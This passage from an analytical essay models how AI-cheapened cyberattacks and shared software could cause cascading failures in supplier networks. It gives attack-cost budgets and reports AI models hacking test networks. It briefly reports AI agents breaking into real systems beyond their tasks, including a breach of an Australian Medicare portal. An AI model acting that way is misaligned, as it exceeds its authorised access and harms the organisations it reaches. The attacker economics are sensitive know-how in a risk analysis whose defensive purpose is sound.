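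Some of the simplifications instead lead the model to underestimate losses. It overestimates how much surviving firms can produce, and it can treat two firms as substitutes because they share an industry code, even when they make different things. It can also miss a cheap essential part if the yearly purchases are too small to report. A small supplier may therefore matter more than its index suggests, even if the national totals are too high. An official with a list of critical firms could check this by asking each one which cheap parts it can't work without, who makes them and how long its stock would last.

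## Failures with a shared cause

A map of who supplies whom can miss a dependency shared by firms that never trade with each other. Suppose the spring maker in the fire-engine chain starts buying from a second coating shop in case the first one fails. If both shops control their ovens with the same software, a fault in it can stop both at once. The software is then a shared cause, meaning a common product, service or weakness that makes many firms fail at the same time without one failure causing another.

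Forscey and colleagues use the word "contagion" for failures with a shared cause, while economists use it for failures that spread, where one firm stops because another has stopped. A second supplier is a good remedy for failures that spread from firm to firm but a poor one for failures with a shared cause.

### What a second supplier is worth

Suppose each coating shop is down 10 percent of the time. If the outages are independent, both shops are down at once 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of the time, so having a second shop cuts the spring maker's risk by a factor of ten.

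Now suppose the software fails 5 percent of the time and stops both shops when it does. For each shop to be down 10 percent of the time in total, it must fail for its own reasons in 5.26 percent of the remaining time, because 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526 = 0.10. The share of time in which both are down is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526² = 0.053, or 5.3 percent.

| Coating shops | All down, if outages are independent | All down, with the shared software |
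| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

The second shop now only halves the risk, and the third hardly reduces it. However many shops the spring maker adds, they will all be down at the same time at least 5 percent of the time. The spring maker could not detect the problem from each shop's reliability record, because each shop is down 10 percent of the time whether or not the outages share a cause. It would have to compare the dates of the outages or ask each shop what it depends on.

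Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They study financial firms whose AI agents all run on the same model, but the mathematics applies to any product that firms share. Suppose firms lose 2 percent of their output on average to faults of their own, and in one week out of a hundred a fault in shared software makes every firm lose another 50 percent. The average loss is 2.5 percent, but in the worst 5 percent of weeks a very large economy loses 12 percent on average, and adding more firms does not lower that figure. Without the shared software it would be 2 percent, because the firms' own bad weeks would average out.

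### Rivals that fail together

In the reference network, random attacks cause a collapse once about 1,563 of the 10,000 firms are down. A shared cause can lower that threshold. Suppose the network consists of 5,000 pairs of rivals, and the two firms in each pair make the same part and sell to the same customers. The threshold stays the same if attacks still hit firms independently, but if both rivals always use the same software, an attack on that software stops them together.

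Let a be the share of firms that the attack stops and u the chance that a customer can't get a given input. The input is missing if the attack stopped both rivals, or if it stopped neither but both lack an input of their own:

u = a + (1 − a)(1 − (1 − u)²)².

This equation has a solution below 1 only while a is at most 8.1 percent, so the network collapses once about 814 firms are down, roughly half the earlier number. Smaller attacks also do far more damage than they do when the attacks are independent. With 500 firms down, about 1,200 others stop, instead of 59.

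An attacker could cause this damage without knowing who supplies whom, as long as firms making the same part bought their software from the same specialist vendor. Real rivals probably share only some of their software, which would put the threshold between the two figures.

### An attack on a provider that banks share

Banks offer the clearest evidence on how the two patterns combine, because the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, records the payments between them. In *Cyberattacks and Financial Stability*, Kotidis and Schreft (2022) studied a real attack on an unnamed technology company that more than 50 banks used to send payments. The company took its systems offline to limit the damage, and the outage lasted several days.

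The shared cause reduced the value of payments sent by the company's customers, relative to other banks, by 26.5 percent during the attack and by 50.7 percent on the first day. Contagion then reached banks with no connection to the company, which received less money than usual and risked running short for their own payments. It stopped there because a few very large banks drew on their reserves, other large banks borrowed in the market, and small ones borrowed from the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve also kept the payment system open late, without which the first-day drop would have been nearly 61 percent.

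The company's customers had other ways to send payments, but these took longer to use and most banks were slow to switch. Even so, *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2025) estimates that the continuity plans of the banks and the company cut the effect by more than half. A slow backup is worth having if it does not depend on the provider that failed. Contagion among manufacturers would be harder to stop, because they cannot produce parts such as springs within hours, the way a central bank can create money.

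A larger provider could do more harm. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, simulated attacks using records of real payments from 2018. In the simulation, an attacked bank receives payments for a day but sends none, so money piles up there. Another bank counts as impaired if its end-of-day reserves are more than two standard deviations below their average over the previous 30 days.

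In the 2020 version of *Cyber risk and the US financial system*, a simulated attack on one of the five most active banks impaired other banks that held, on average, 38 percent of the remaining bank assets. The average fell to 31 percent of the network in the published version (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022). For a simulated attack on a service provider shared by several large and medium-sized banks, the figure in the 2020 version was 60 percent. That seems to include the provider's own customers, so comparing it with 38 percent overstates how much further the damage spread.

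The 2020 version also tested whether small banks could bring down a large one. On 23 of 250 business days, the joint failure of a group of banks with assets under $10 billion each would have impaired at least one of the top five. On those days, the smallest sufficient group had 24 members on average. This supports part of the fear about small suppliers, but it also shows how much depends on the large firm's reserves that day. Eisenbach and colleagues therefore recommend better security at small banks and larger reserves at the biggest ones, which would help no matter which small banks failed.

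An attack does more damage during a crisis. *When It Rains, It Pours* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2025) estimates that an attack would have had about 50 percent more impact in February and March 2020, when the pandemic began, than in the rest of that year.

### Reach and duration

A shared cause can affect many users without doing lasting harm. In October 2021, a mistake during routine maintenance cut billions of people off from Facebook's services, but only for six hours. Forscey and colleagues note that the failure also locked the company's staff out of the systems they needed to repair. If regaining access had taken weeks, many small businesses that relied on Facebook would have suffered much more.

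The attack on Change Healthcare caused disruption for much longer. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*, criminals encrypted this subsidiary's systems on 21 February 2024, and the company disconnected them to prevent further harm. More than eight weeks later, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2024) wrote that the attack was still disrupting health care and billing operations nationwide. HHS's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions* calls the attack's magnitude unprecedented.

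HIPAA Journal, a trade publication, reported in August 2025 that the attack had affected 192.7 million people. That number counts people whose data the attack exposed, not patients who went without care, so it doesn't measure the size of the outage. The duration is more relevant, because a single compromise caused disruption across a whole country for longer than the five weeks that firms in the reference network stay down. But a disrupted firm doesn't necessarily stop operating, since a clinic that can't send bills can keep treating patients until it runs out of money.

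*Cyber Vulnerabilities at Large US Financial Institutions and Their Third-Party Service Providers* (Chang, Dice and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a catastrophic event at a provider shared by financial firms could cost up to about 60 times as much as a routine incident. Most of the loss would come from interrupted business.

### Components inside other products

A firm can list the services it pays for, but it may not know which components are inside the software it buys. Log4j is a free component that many programs use to record their activity. In late 2021, researchers disclosed a flaw that could let outsiders take over the machines running it. The volunteers who maintain Log4j took two weeks to release a fix, then had to release two more.

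*Propagation Model for SSC attacks* (Grgic, Maksimovic and Laskov, 2026) cites an estimate that the Log4j flaw reached more than 17,000 packages in the main public library for the programming language Java. In 2025, about 13 percent of nearly 300 million Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions. A shared weakness can therefore remain in use years after a fix is available.

Containing a flawed component does not necessarily make a program vulnerable, though. Grgic and colleagues separate four conditions:

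1. The component is present.
2. The flawed part is still inside it.
3. The program can reach that part while running.
4. Input from outsiders can get to it.

The researchers examined three programs that contained Log4j. All three met the first two conditions. The researchers also tested four inventory tools, which list the components in a program, but these could not check the other two conditions. Using different tools, they found no direct route to the flawed part in any of the programs. They did find a plausible path for outside input in one program and a weaker path in another.

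Counting every program that contains a flawed component therefore tends to overstate how many firms an attacker could stop. Grgic and colleagues cite research in which 97.5 percent of the warnings from such tools were false alarms. But their own test may miss vulnerable programs, because they searched for direct calls from a program to the flawed part, and Log4j can reach that part itself when it records a message.

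Attacks through shared software have already stopped many small firms at once. Forscey and colleagues report that in 2021 criminals used a flaw in one IT management tool, Kaseya, to infect between 800 and 1,500 businesses. Even 1,500 businesses would be only about 0.6 percent of the 243,399 firms in the Hungarian network, far below the share that causes a collapse in the reference network. An attack of that size could still stop one of the few firms that are critical on their own.

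### Whether more variety would help

If firms used many different products, a flaw in one would stop only some of them. The main objection to such variety is that a few large vendors may be harder to attack than many small ones. Eisenbach and colleagues point out that a provider serving many small banks can afford specialists whom none of those banks could hire alone. They also warn that each customer may leave it to the others to check the provider's security.

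The effect of variety depends on how much of the network each product covers. Suppose the firms in the reference network are split randomly and equally among several products that fail independently. The table gives the chance that more than 15.6 percent of firms are down in any given week because of these failures.

| Products in use | If each fails in 1% of weeks | If each fails in 3% of weeks |
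| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 3% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 11.5% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 0.004% | 0.3% |

Four products make a collapse more likely than one does, even if all are equally reliable, because losing any of the four stops a quarter of the firms. Ten are safer than one if all are equally reliable, but riskier if each fails three times as often as the single product would. Twenty are safer than one even if each fails three times as often. A policy that replaced one dominant vendor with a handful could therefore raise the risk of a collapse while lowering the risk that every firm stops at once.

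These figures assume that failures are independent, but an attacker can make them happen together. Nagaraj and Lee show that dividing users into separate groups limits the damage from one break-in, but not from an attacker who can enter every group at once. They therefore argue that the groups need separate passwords and separate software suppliers. Products from different vendors may still contain the same component, as many did with Log4j, so buying from several vendors doesn't guarantee variety.

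Shared products also attract attackers. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the attacker's gain from breaking a shared product grows with its number of users, while the cost stays the same. If stopping one firm is worth 1 unit and attacking the product costs 500 units more than attacking a single firm, the product is the better target once it has more than 501 users. Doubling that extra cost through better defences raises the threshold to 1,001 users. But the model compares attacking the product only with attacking a single firm. If AI agents could cheaply stop hundreds of firms one by one, attackers would have less reason to attack a well-defended vendor.

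Nagaraj and Lee also warn against taking comfort from past incidents. They argue that most attackers want money and avoid targets that would provoke a government, so few past incidents were attempts at the worst case. This is plausible, but the same reasoning could explain away the absence of any disaster. Their numbers are illustrative, so the argument is a reason to test severe scenarios but not evidence that one is likely.

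Software variety is most valuable among suppliers of the same part. If the network of paired rivals has only two software products, and the rivals in each pair use different ones, the failure of one product stops half of all firms. Every remaining firm still has a working supplier for both of its inputs, so no cascade follows, provided each surviving rival can double its output. Even if rivals lack that much spare capacity, a buyer gains more from a second coating shop that uses different software than from a third that uses the same software.

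## What AI agents change about attacks on many firms

A shared product lets an attacker stop many firms with one break-in. Stopping them one at a time used to take skilled work on each firm, and for most small firms that work cost more than an attacker could gain. AI agents now do much of it for the price of computing time. The first premise of the threat argument is that this makes break-ins cheap and numerous. There is strong evidence that break-ins have become cheap, but much less evidence that agents can stop many firms from delivering.

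### Why criminals spared most small firms

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) asked why most internet users come to no harm each year although many have weak security. They argue that an attacker who targets huge numbers of people has to make a profit on average. Knowing a dog's name may occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

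Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) separates scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on the number of victims, from attacks that need effort for each victim. Roitzsch (2010), in *Plight of the Targeted Attacker*, illustrates the difference with a campaign that sent 350 million spam emails and earned $2,800. If the campaign cost as much as it earned, the same money would have paid for an hour of minimum-wage work on each of only 386 people.

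Attackers also have to find victims worth the effort. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley considers an attack that is profitable against one target in 10,000. An attacker who needs one success in 20 attempts must find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. By comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among those without it.

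A successful break-in doesn't bring in money by itself. Banks reverse most fraudulent transfers, so password thieves need go-betweens to send the money on in a form the bank can't recover. Herley concludes that most assets escape harm because nobody targets them, whatever the state of their defences. But the difficulty of getting money out protects firms only against attackers who want money. A state that wants the coating shop to stop delivering doesn't have to turn the break-in into cash.

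### What a cheaper attempt changes

Let c be the cost of one attempt, p the chance that it succeeds and g the average gain from a success. Attacks pay if

p × g > c.

Suppose a criminal gains an average of £40,000 from each small firm they halt, including those that refuse to pay, and one attempt in 20 succeeds. Each attempt then brings in £2,000 on average. If an attempt takes a skilled person a week and costs £4,000, the criminal loses money and leaves small firms alone.

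| Cost per attempt | Success rate needed to break even | Profit per attempt if 5% succeed | Smallest gain worth pursuing if 5% succeed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £4,000 | 10% | −£2,000 | £80,000 |
| £400 | 1% | £1,600 | £8,000 |
| £40 | 0.1% | £1,960 | £800 |

The first tenfold cut in cost turns a loss into a profit. The second adds only £360 to the profit per attempt, but it makes victims who would yield as little as £800 worth attacking.

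Lower costs also make choosing victims well less important. If Herley's attack became 100 times cheaper, one success in 2,000 attempts would be enough, and the attacker would need a sign only five times as common among profitable targets as among others. If one success in 10,000 were enough, the attacker could choose at random.

Some victims would earn an attacker too little to justify even cheap automated labour. Each email in the spam campaign earned less than a thousandth of a cent. Roitzsch assumes targeting might raise the success rate 4.5-fold, which would justify spending about three thousandths of a cent more per email. An AI model that personalised emails for a hundredth of a cent each would still be too expensive.

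An attacker who wants attrition needs a budget instead of a profit:

weekly cost = firms to stop each week × c ÷ p.

In the reference network, a collapse takes just over 310 new compromises a week. If one attempt in 20 succeeds, an attacker needs about 6,200 attempts a week. At £4,000 each, these would cost about £25 million and occupy 6,200 skilled people. A large state could probably find the money more easily than the people. At £40 each, the attempts would cost about £250,000 a week.

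Roitzsch notes that mass production lowers the value of what criminals steal, such as passwords. But for an attacker trying to cause a cascade, additional victims become more valuable as the attack grows. In the reference network, the first 500 firms attacked stop 59 others, and the third 500 attacked stop another 859.

### What the tests measured

Whether agents can supply so many compromises depends on four quantities:

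- the cost per attempt
- the success rate, which is the chance of breaking in multiplied by the chance that a break-in stops deliveries
- the number of attempts an attacker can make at the same time
- the attacker's knowledge of who supplies whom.

The best evidence on the cost of attacks and on breaking in comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. That network was small and weakly defended. AISI then spent five months building and securing a harder one, Zero Energy, without deliberately planting a way in.

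AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved the cyber test without human help in every completed run, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

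So a break-in can now cost far less than a skilled person's weekly wage. The perfect success rate is harder to apply to real firms, because AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses in public versions and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network, so the test could not show whether a model would escape detection or do real damage. But Zero Energy followed many standard defensive practices that a nine-person shop may well neglect.

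In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested the model on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones, 39 percent of the hard ones and none at the top level. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14 and 17 percent at the three lower levels.

On Zero Energy, one model always won and another always lost, which suggests that success depends mostly on how a network's defences compare with a model's ability. Luck matters more when the two are closely matched, as in Mythos Preview's three successes out of ten. If the same is true of real firms, attacking a well-defended firm repeatedly gains little, but a new model could expose many firms that were safe from its predecessor a few months earlier.

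OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, and AISI's results support that rating. A model can meet OpenAI's definition by devising and carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. This criterion measures how difficult a target the model can defeat, not how many firms it could stop at once.

### Attacks on real organisations

Herley argued that two billion internet users can't each face a persistent attacker, because even two million attackers would be outnumbered 1,000 to one. AI agents weaken this argument because their number depends on computers rather than people. If every attempt took 15.4 hours, about 570 agents running continuously could make the 6,200 weekly attempts, for about $1 million in model use.

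The best-documented campaign was much smaller. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model for espionage against about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. If people must still do the rest, the same staff can handle only five to ten times as many targets. The Astra models needed no human help in AISI's test. If they also needed none against real firms, that limit would no longer apply.

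Attacks became more common in autumn 2026. In September, the journalist Alexander Martin wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In November, he reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September. Attackers were combining freely available hacking software with cheap AI models, including open models that anyone can download. AISI found that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier, so limiting access to the newest models may only delay attackers.

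The NCSC found these tools fast, exhaustive and cheap to run at scale. But they exploited no new weaknesses, and their noise made them easy to detect, although future versions might be stealthier. Noise would be a serious problem for an attrition campaign. At 6,200 attempts a week, each of the 10,000 firms in the reference network would face an attempt about every eleven days, and defenders would almost certainly notice the pattern if firms reported these attempts.

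Agents have also broken into real organisations without anyone asking them to. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported that the government was not told until September, and that the prime minister called the direct effects minor. That summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic methods such as reusing exposed credentials.

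### Knowledge of the network

The evidence on knowledge is the weakest. In AISI's test, the models navigated one unfamiliar company's computers. Mapping who supplies whom across a country is a different task, and even governments struggle with it. Agents could reduce the work of researching each firm, which Herley counted among the efforts that don't scale, but none of these tests measured whether agents can reconstruct a supplier network.

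Attacking many firms can partly replace knowing which ones matter. In the Hungarian network, where 32 of 91,595 firms were critical on their own, an attacker choosing at random would have to stop about 2,000 firms for an even chance of stopping at least one of the 32. If one attempt in 20 succeeds and each attempt costs $168, that would cost about $6.7 million. An attacker who relied on skilled people would have had much more reason to find out which firms were critical.

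### When more effort helps the defender

When finding software flaws takes less effort, both attackers and defenders benefit, since software makers can look for flaws too. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modelled attacks through undiscovered software flaws. In their model, growing investment by both sides favours the attacker at low levels and the defender at high levels.

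As a simplified example, suppose an attacker and a software maker each find any given flaw in a program with probability q, independently of each other. The attacker can use a flaw only if the attacker finds it and the maker misses it, which has probability q(1 − q). This probability is highest when q is one half, because the attacker finds few flaws when both sides search little, and the maker has already fixed nearly all of them when both search a lot.

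Small firms don't always install available fixes. If a firm installs each one with 80 percent probability, the attacker's chance per flaw becomes q(1 − 0.8q).

| Share of flaws each side finds | Chance of at least one usable flaw if the firm installs every fix | If it installs four in five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% | 62% |
| 50% | 94% | 97% |
| 90% | 61% | 95% |
| 99% | 9% | 90% |

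A firm that installs every fix eventually regains its original level of safety if both sides invest heavily. But a firm that misses one fix in five stays exposed almost regardless of how hard the software maker works. The shift towards defence may therefore benefit large, well-run firms long before their small suppliers.

The published abstract of *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* suggests that the result may help in understanding AI that mainly scales up existing capabilities. That description fits the current hacking tools, which the NCSC observed give a typical attacker no new capabilities. It fits the Astra models less well, since AISI saw them form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools.

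### The case for established controls

Some security professionals think the danger has been exaggerated. Johnson (2026) collects several of their arguments in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, an article for the news site CyberScoop. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne rejects the inference that AI able to hack anything would control everything. Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, points out that the most capable models need extremely expensive machines found almost only in data centres, so they could not copy themselves across the internet and keep running. Matt Hartman, a former US cybersecurity official, recommends that companies monitor their agents, restrict their permissions and detect unusual behaviour.

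These are good arguments against an AI takeover, but attrition requires much less. A state can rent computers or run an open model, and it doesn't need to control the internet to shut down a valve maker. Hartman's controls depend on the operator wanting to restrain its agents, and a hostile state doesn't want to.

Ciaran Martin's objection is more relevant. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that a swarm of agents might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Martin replied that Amodei had not explained how the attack would work, how the swarm would persist or how it would escape law enforcement. Attackers who target suppliers have to solve similar problems, because their campaign must continue for weeks while police and security companies try to shut it down.

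Another reason for doubt is that, according to the NCSC, standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. If most small firms followed it, attackers would have far fewer easy targets. But the agency's head, Richard Horne, warned that attackers can now find and exploit at scale weaknesses that organisations used to tolerate.

AI attackers also played little part in the largest recent theft, according to the security executive Ori Segal. In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance after months of preparation that included sham job interviews. Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the only new step was hijacking one of Binance's own AI tools, and that the other steps needed no AI. This fits Herley's economic argument, since billions of dollars justify almost any amount of skilled labour. The theft is weaker evidence about small firms,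 because they were never worth that much effort to attack.

### From a test network to thousands of stopped firms

AISI's runs ended once the model broke in. An attrition campaign succeeds only if firms stop delivering, and no test has measured how often a break-in has that effect. If one attempt in five gets in and one break-in in four halts deliveries, the success rate is 5 percent, as in the examples above. If only one break-in in 40 halts deliveries, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts.

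The number of compromises required is also far beyond anything on record. If a network the size of Hungary's, with 243,399 firms, had the same threshold as the reference network, keeping enough firms down would take about 7,600 new compromises a week. Black Kite counted 7,551 publicly disclosed ransomware victims in a year. Many victims never become public, but counting them would not close a gap this wide.

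Money may not be the main obstacle, because the attacker could run out of vulnerable firms first. At one success in 20 and $168 per attempt, those 7,600 compromises would cost about $26 million a week in model use. But if agents can stop only the weakest 5 percent of firms in the reference network, and those firms are scattered at random, the attacker can never hold more than 500 down at once, however cheap the attempts become. With all 500 down, about 59 others would also stop and the rest would keep working. Random attacks can cause a collapse in this network only if more than 15.6 percent of firms are vulnerable at the same time, or about 8 percent if rival suppliers always share software.

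## Attrition as a race between loss and repair

The second premise of the threat argument is that compromised firms stay down long enough for their outages to overlap. If each firm recovers before attackers shut down the next, even cheap attacks achieve little. Whether outages overlap depends on how often attacks succeed, how long a repair takes and how many repairs can happen at once.

### How many firms are down at once

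Let L be the number of successful attacks a working firm suffers per year, and T the average length of an outage in years. If a share f of all firms is down, attacks stop (1 − f)L of the firms per year, while f ÷ T of them return to work. The share stops changing when the two rates are equal, which gives

f = LT ÷ (1 + LT).

Suppose every working firm in the reference network suffers one successful attack a year. If each outage lasts five weeks, LT is 5/52, so 8.8 percent of the firms are down at any moment.

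The reference network collapses once random attacks keep 15.6 percent (5/32) of firms down, which requires LT to reach 5/27. The table shows how often attacks must succeed to reach this threshold for different outage lengths.

| Average outage | Successful attacks per working firm per year | Successful attacks per week on all 10,000 firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 68 | 10,900 |
| 1 week | 9.6 | 1,563 |
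| 5 weeks | 1.9 | 313 |
| 10 weeks | 0.96 | 156 |
| 26 weeks | 0.37 | 60 |

These rates describe an invented network and are not an estimate for any country. They would also be very hard for attackers to sustain. With five-week outages, attackers would have to stop the average firm again after every 27 weeks of work, which means about 16,250 successful attacks a year against 10,000 firms. The formula also assumes that a repaired firm is as easy to stop as before. If victims fix the weakness that let the attackers in, L falls as the campaign goes on.

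The formula uses only the average length of an outage. If nine in ten compromised firms resumed deliveries after three days and the tenth took 46 weeks, the average would still be about five weeks, and just as many firms would be down at once. A finding that most small firms recover within days would therefore not by itself refute the premise. But customers have time to replace a supplier that is gone for most of a year, so a few very long outages probably do less harm than many five-week ones.

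### How long cyber attacks stop a firm

The attacks on the banks' payment provider and on Change Healthcare give a rough range for outage length, from several days to more than eight weeks. In the reference network, a collapse would take about 14 successful attacks per firm per year if every outage lasted five days, but only 1.2 if every outage lasted eight weeks.

Neither victim was much like a nine-person coating shop. A small shop has fewer machines to restore and may be able to go back to paper, but it may have nobody who knows how to rebuild its systems. The two cases don't show which effect is larger. They show that outages can last several weeks, but not that this is typical. Better evidence would include when each victim resumed deliveries, which can happen long before or long after a firm's computers are back to normal.

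### When repair teams run out

The formula treats T as fixed, as if every repair began immediately. If a team of specialists has to spend five weeks at each compromised firm, and every working firm suffers one successful attack a year, then 877 firms are down at any moment and 877 teams are just enough to keep up.

With only 500 teams, the network can complete 5,200 repairs a year. The queue grows until so few firms are working that attacks shut down only 5,200 a year. At that point, 5,200 firms are working and the other 48 percent are down. Of the firms that are down at any moment, 500 are being repaired and 4,300 are waiting for a team.

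| Repair teams | Compromised firms | Average outage, including the wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 877 or more | 8.8% | 5 weeks |
| 850 | 11.6% | 6.8 weeks |
| 812 | 15.6% | 9.6 weeks |
| 700 | 27.2% | 19 weeks |
| 500 | 48% | 48 weeks |

About 812 teams are just enough to keep the network from collapsing. With fewer, most of the firms that escaped attack would also stop operating for lack of inputs.

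The number of firms down rises so steeply because firms have to queue for repair. While some teams are free, one more successful attack deprives the network of five weeks of one firm's work. Once every team is busy, each new victim also lengthens the wait for every firm that joins the queue later.

A network with 900 teams and one attack per firm per year would reach the threshold if the attack rate rose by 11 percent, even though it would look safe because 23 teams would be idle. With unlimited teams, the rate would have to rise by 93 percent.

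A shortage of repair teams therefore makes the attacker's task much easier. With unlimited teams, the attacker has to stop 313 firms a week to reach the threshold. With 500 teams, which complete 100 repairs a week, an attacker who stops more than 100 firms a week will eventually reach it. If attacks begin at one per firm per year, a network with 500 teams takes roughly four months to reach the threshold, and the repair queue grows for most of that time, which gives the defenders some warning.

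For a network the size of Hungary's, with 243,399 firms, the same calculation gives nearly 20,000 teams. Black Kite's 7,551 ransomware victims would occupy only about 730 teams if each needed one for five weeks. The real repair workforce must be larger, because the count is incomplete and firms' own technicians do some of the work. But the market funds responders according to current levels of crime, so it is unlikely to keep thousands of extra teams on standby for a campaign that may never happen.

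Repairs may also slow as damage spreads. Danziger and Barabási (2022), in *Recovery coupling in multilayer networks*, note that repairing one network takes resources that other networks typically supply. They also note that there is little empirical evidence for direct dependence, in which a failure in one network immediately causes failures in another. Suppose a repair in the reference network takes five weeks when all firms are working and ten weeks when only half are. Even with unlimited repair teams, the network would then collapse at about 1.35 successful attacks per firm per year instead of 1.93.

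### Why a collapsed network needs extra repairs

If the reference network collapses when attackers stop one more firm, repairing that firm does not restore the network. Even if crews repaired every attacked firm, the network could rebuild itself only if more than 38 percent of its firms were still working. It needs a larger share while attackers are still keeping some firms from working.

| Firms that attackers hold down | Firms that must be working for the network to rebuild itself |
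| --- | --- |
| 0% | 38% |
| 5% | 42% |
| 10% | 48% |
| 15% | 60% |

A healthy network can keep working with 15 percent of its firms disabled. Once the same network has shrunk to half its firms, it recovers only if repairs reduce the share that attackers keep disabled to below about 11 percent. Physicists call this hysteresis, meaning that a system's state depends on its past as well as on present conditions.

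Networks can show hysteresis even when their nodes recover by themselves. *Spontaneous recovery in dynamical networks* (Majdandzic, Podobnik and colleagues) models a single network of this kind. As Valdez and colleagues summarise it, a node fails either spontaneously or because too few of its neighbours are active, and becomes active again after some time. The later *Multiple Tipping Points and Optimal Repairing in Interacting Networks* (Majdandzic, Braunstein and colleagues, 2015) gives equations for two such networks.

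In the later paper's main example, every node has 16 neighbours, and a node with eight or fewer active neighbours is down 60 percent of the time. For a single isolated network, the equations predict a collapse when about 28 percent of the nodes have faults of their own. The share of active nodes then drops from nearly two thirds to less than a third. The network recovers only when the share of nodes with faults of their own falls below about 18 percent, so crews have to repair more than a third of those faults to undo a collapse that a single extra fault could have triggered.

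Small networks sometimes recover by chance. When Majdandzic and colleagues simulated two linked networks of 100 nodes each, random fluctuations made them collapse and recover repeatedly, even though the failure rates stayed constant. Fluctuations matter less in a larger network, so a small industry might restart this way, but a national economy could not rely on it.

The paper also examines the smallest number of repairs needed to revive two collapsed networks. Sometimes it was best to repair only one network, and sometimes to divide the repairs between both. The order of the repairs made no difference. However, this result assumes that crews finish before many of the repaired nodes fail again, which an attrition campaign tries to prevent.

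Prices from 2005 to 2014 for insurance against default by 26 governments served as a check on the model. In Europe and Latin America, these prices switched between two distinct states, much as the simulated networks did. This is evidence about how fear spreads among investors, but weak evidence about deliveries of parts such as springs.

Repairs can also begin during a cascade. Di Muro, La Rocca and colleagues (2015), in *Recovery of Interdependent Networks*, studied two networks in which each node needs a partner in the other. At each step, crews can repair a pair of failed partners only if both are next to the working part of their own network. A node farther away would fail again immediately because it would still be cut off from the working part.

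The networks always ended up either fully restored or fully collapsed. In a calculation with five links per node and a 50 percent chance of repairing each eligible pair per step, they recovered after one network had lost 60.8 percent of its nodes, but collapsed after a loss of 60.9 percent. Without repair, they would have collapsed after a loss of about 53 percent, so repair raised the loss they could survive by only about eight percentage points, even with unlimited repair crews.

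Di Muro and colleagues considered a single initial shock, but attrition is closer to the continuing shocks that Wei and Fan (2019) modeled in *Persistent Threshold Dynamics with Recovery in Complex Networks*. Their networks withstand a small shock but may collapse after a larger one. Whether such a network stayed active or collapsed depended on the rate of new failures relative to the rate of recovery.

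### Ukraine's power system

Russia's strikes on Ukraine's power system since 2022 are a physical example of a long race between damage and repair. In November 2026, Ukraine's nuclear plants had to reduce output after an attack on its energy infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says nuclear plants cut generating capacity after Russian attacks* (2026). President Volodymyr Zelensky said Russia had launched 289 drones and 76 missiles in one night. This was a small cascade, in which damage to the grid reduced output at the plants that feed it. The plants could return to normal once workers had repaired the grid.

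The table lists Ukraine's available generating capacity over time, with the latest figure first. The January 2026 figure is from *Мощность энергосистемы Украины сократилась* (2026), a summary of a Forbes article by the Russian news site Lenta.ru. The figure for the period before the winter of 2024/25 is an estimate by DiXi Group, a Ukrainian think tank. The other figures are from the International Energy Agency (IEA).

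| Time | Available capacity |
| --- | --- |
| January 2026 | 11 GW |
| Before winter 2024/25 | More than 15 GW |
| After the attacks of spring 2024 | 12 GW |
| A year after the 2022 invasion | 19 GW |
| Before the invasion | 38 GW |

The figures suggest that the balance between loss and repair shifted back and forth, though the three sources may not define capacity in the same way, and the IEA attributes part of the first year's loss to Russian occupation. According to DiXi Group, having more than 15 GW let Ukraine avoid widespread and regular scheduled blackouts in the winter of 2024/25. A year later the country needed about 18 GW and lacked nearly 40 percent of that.

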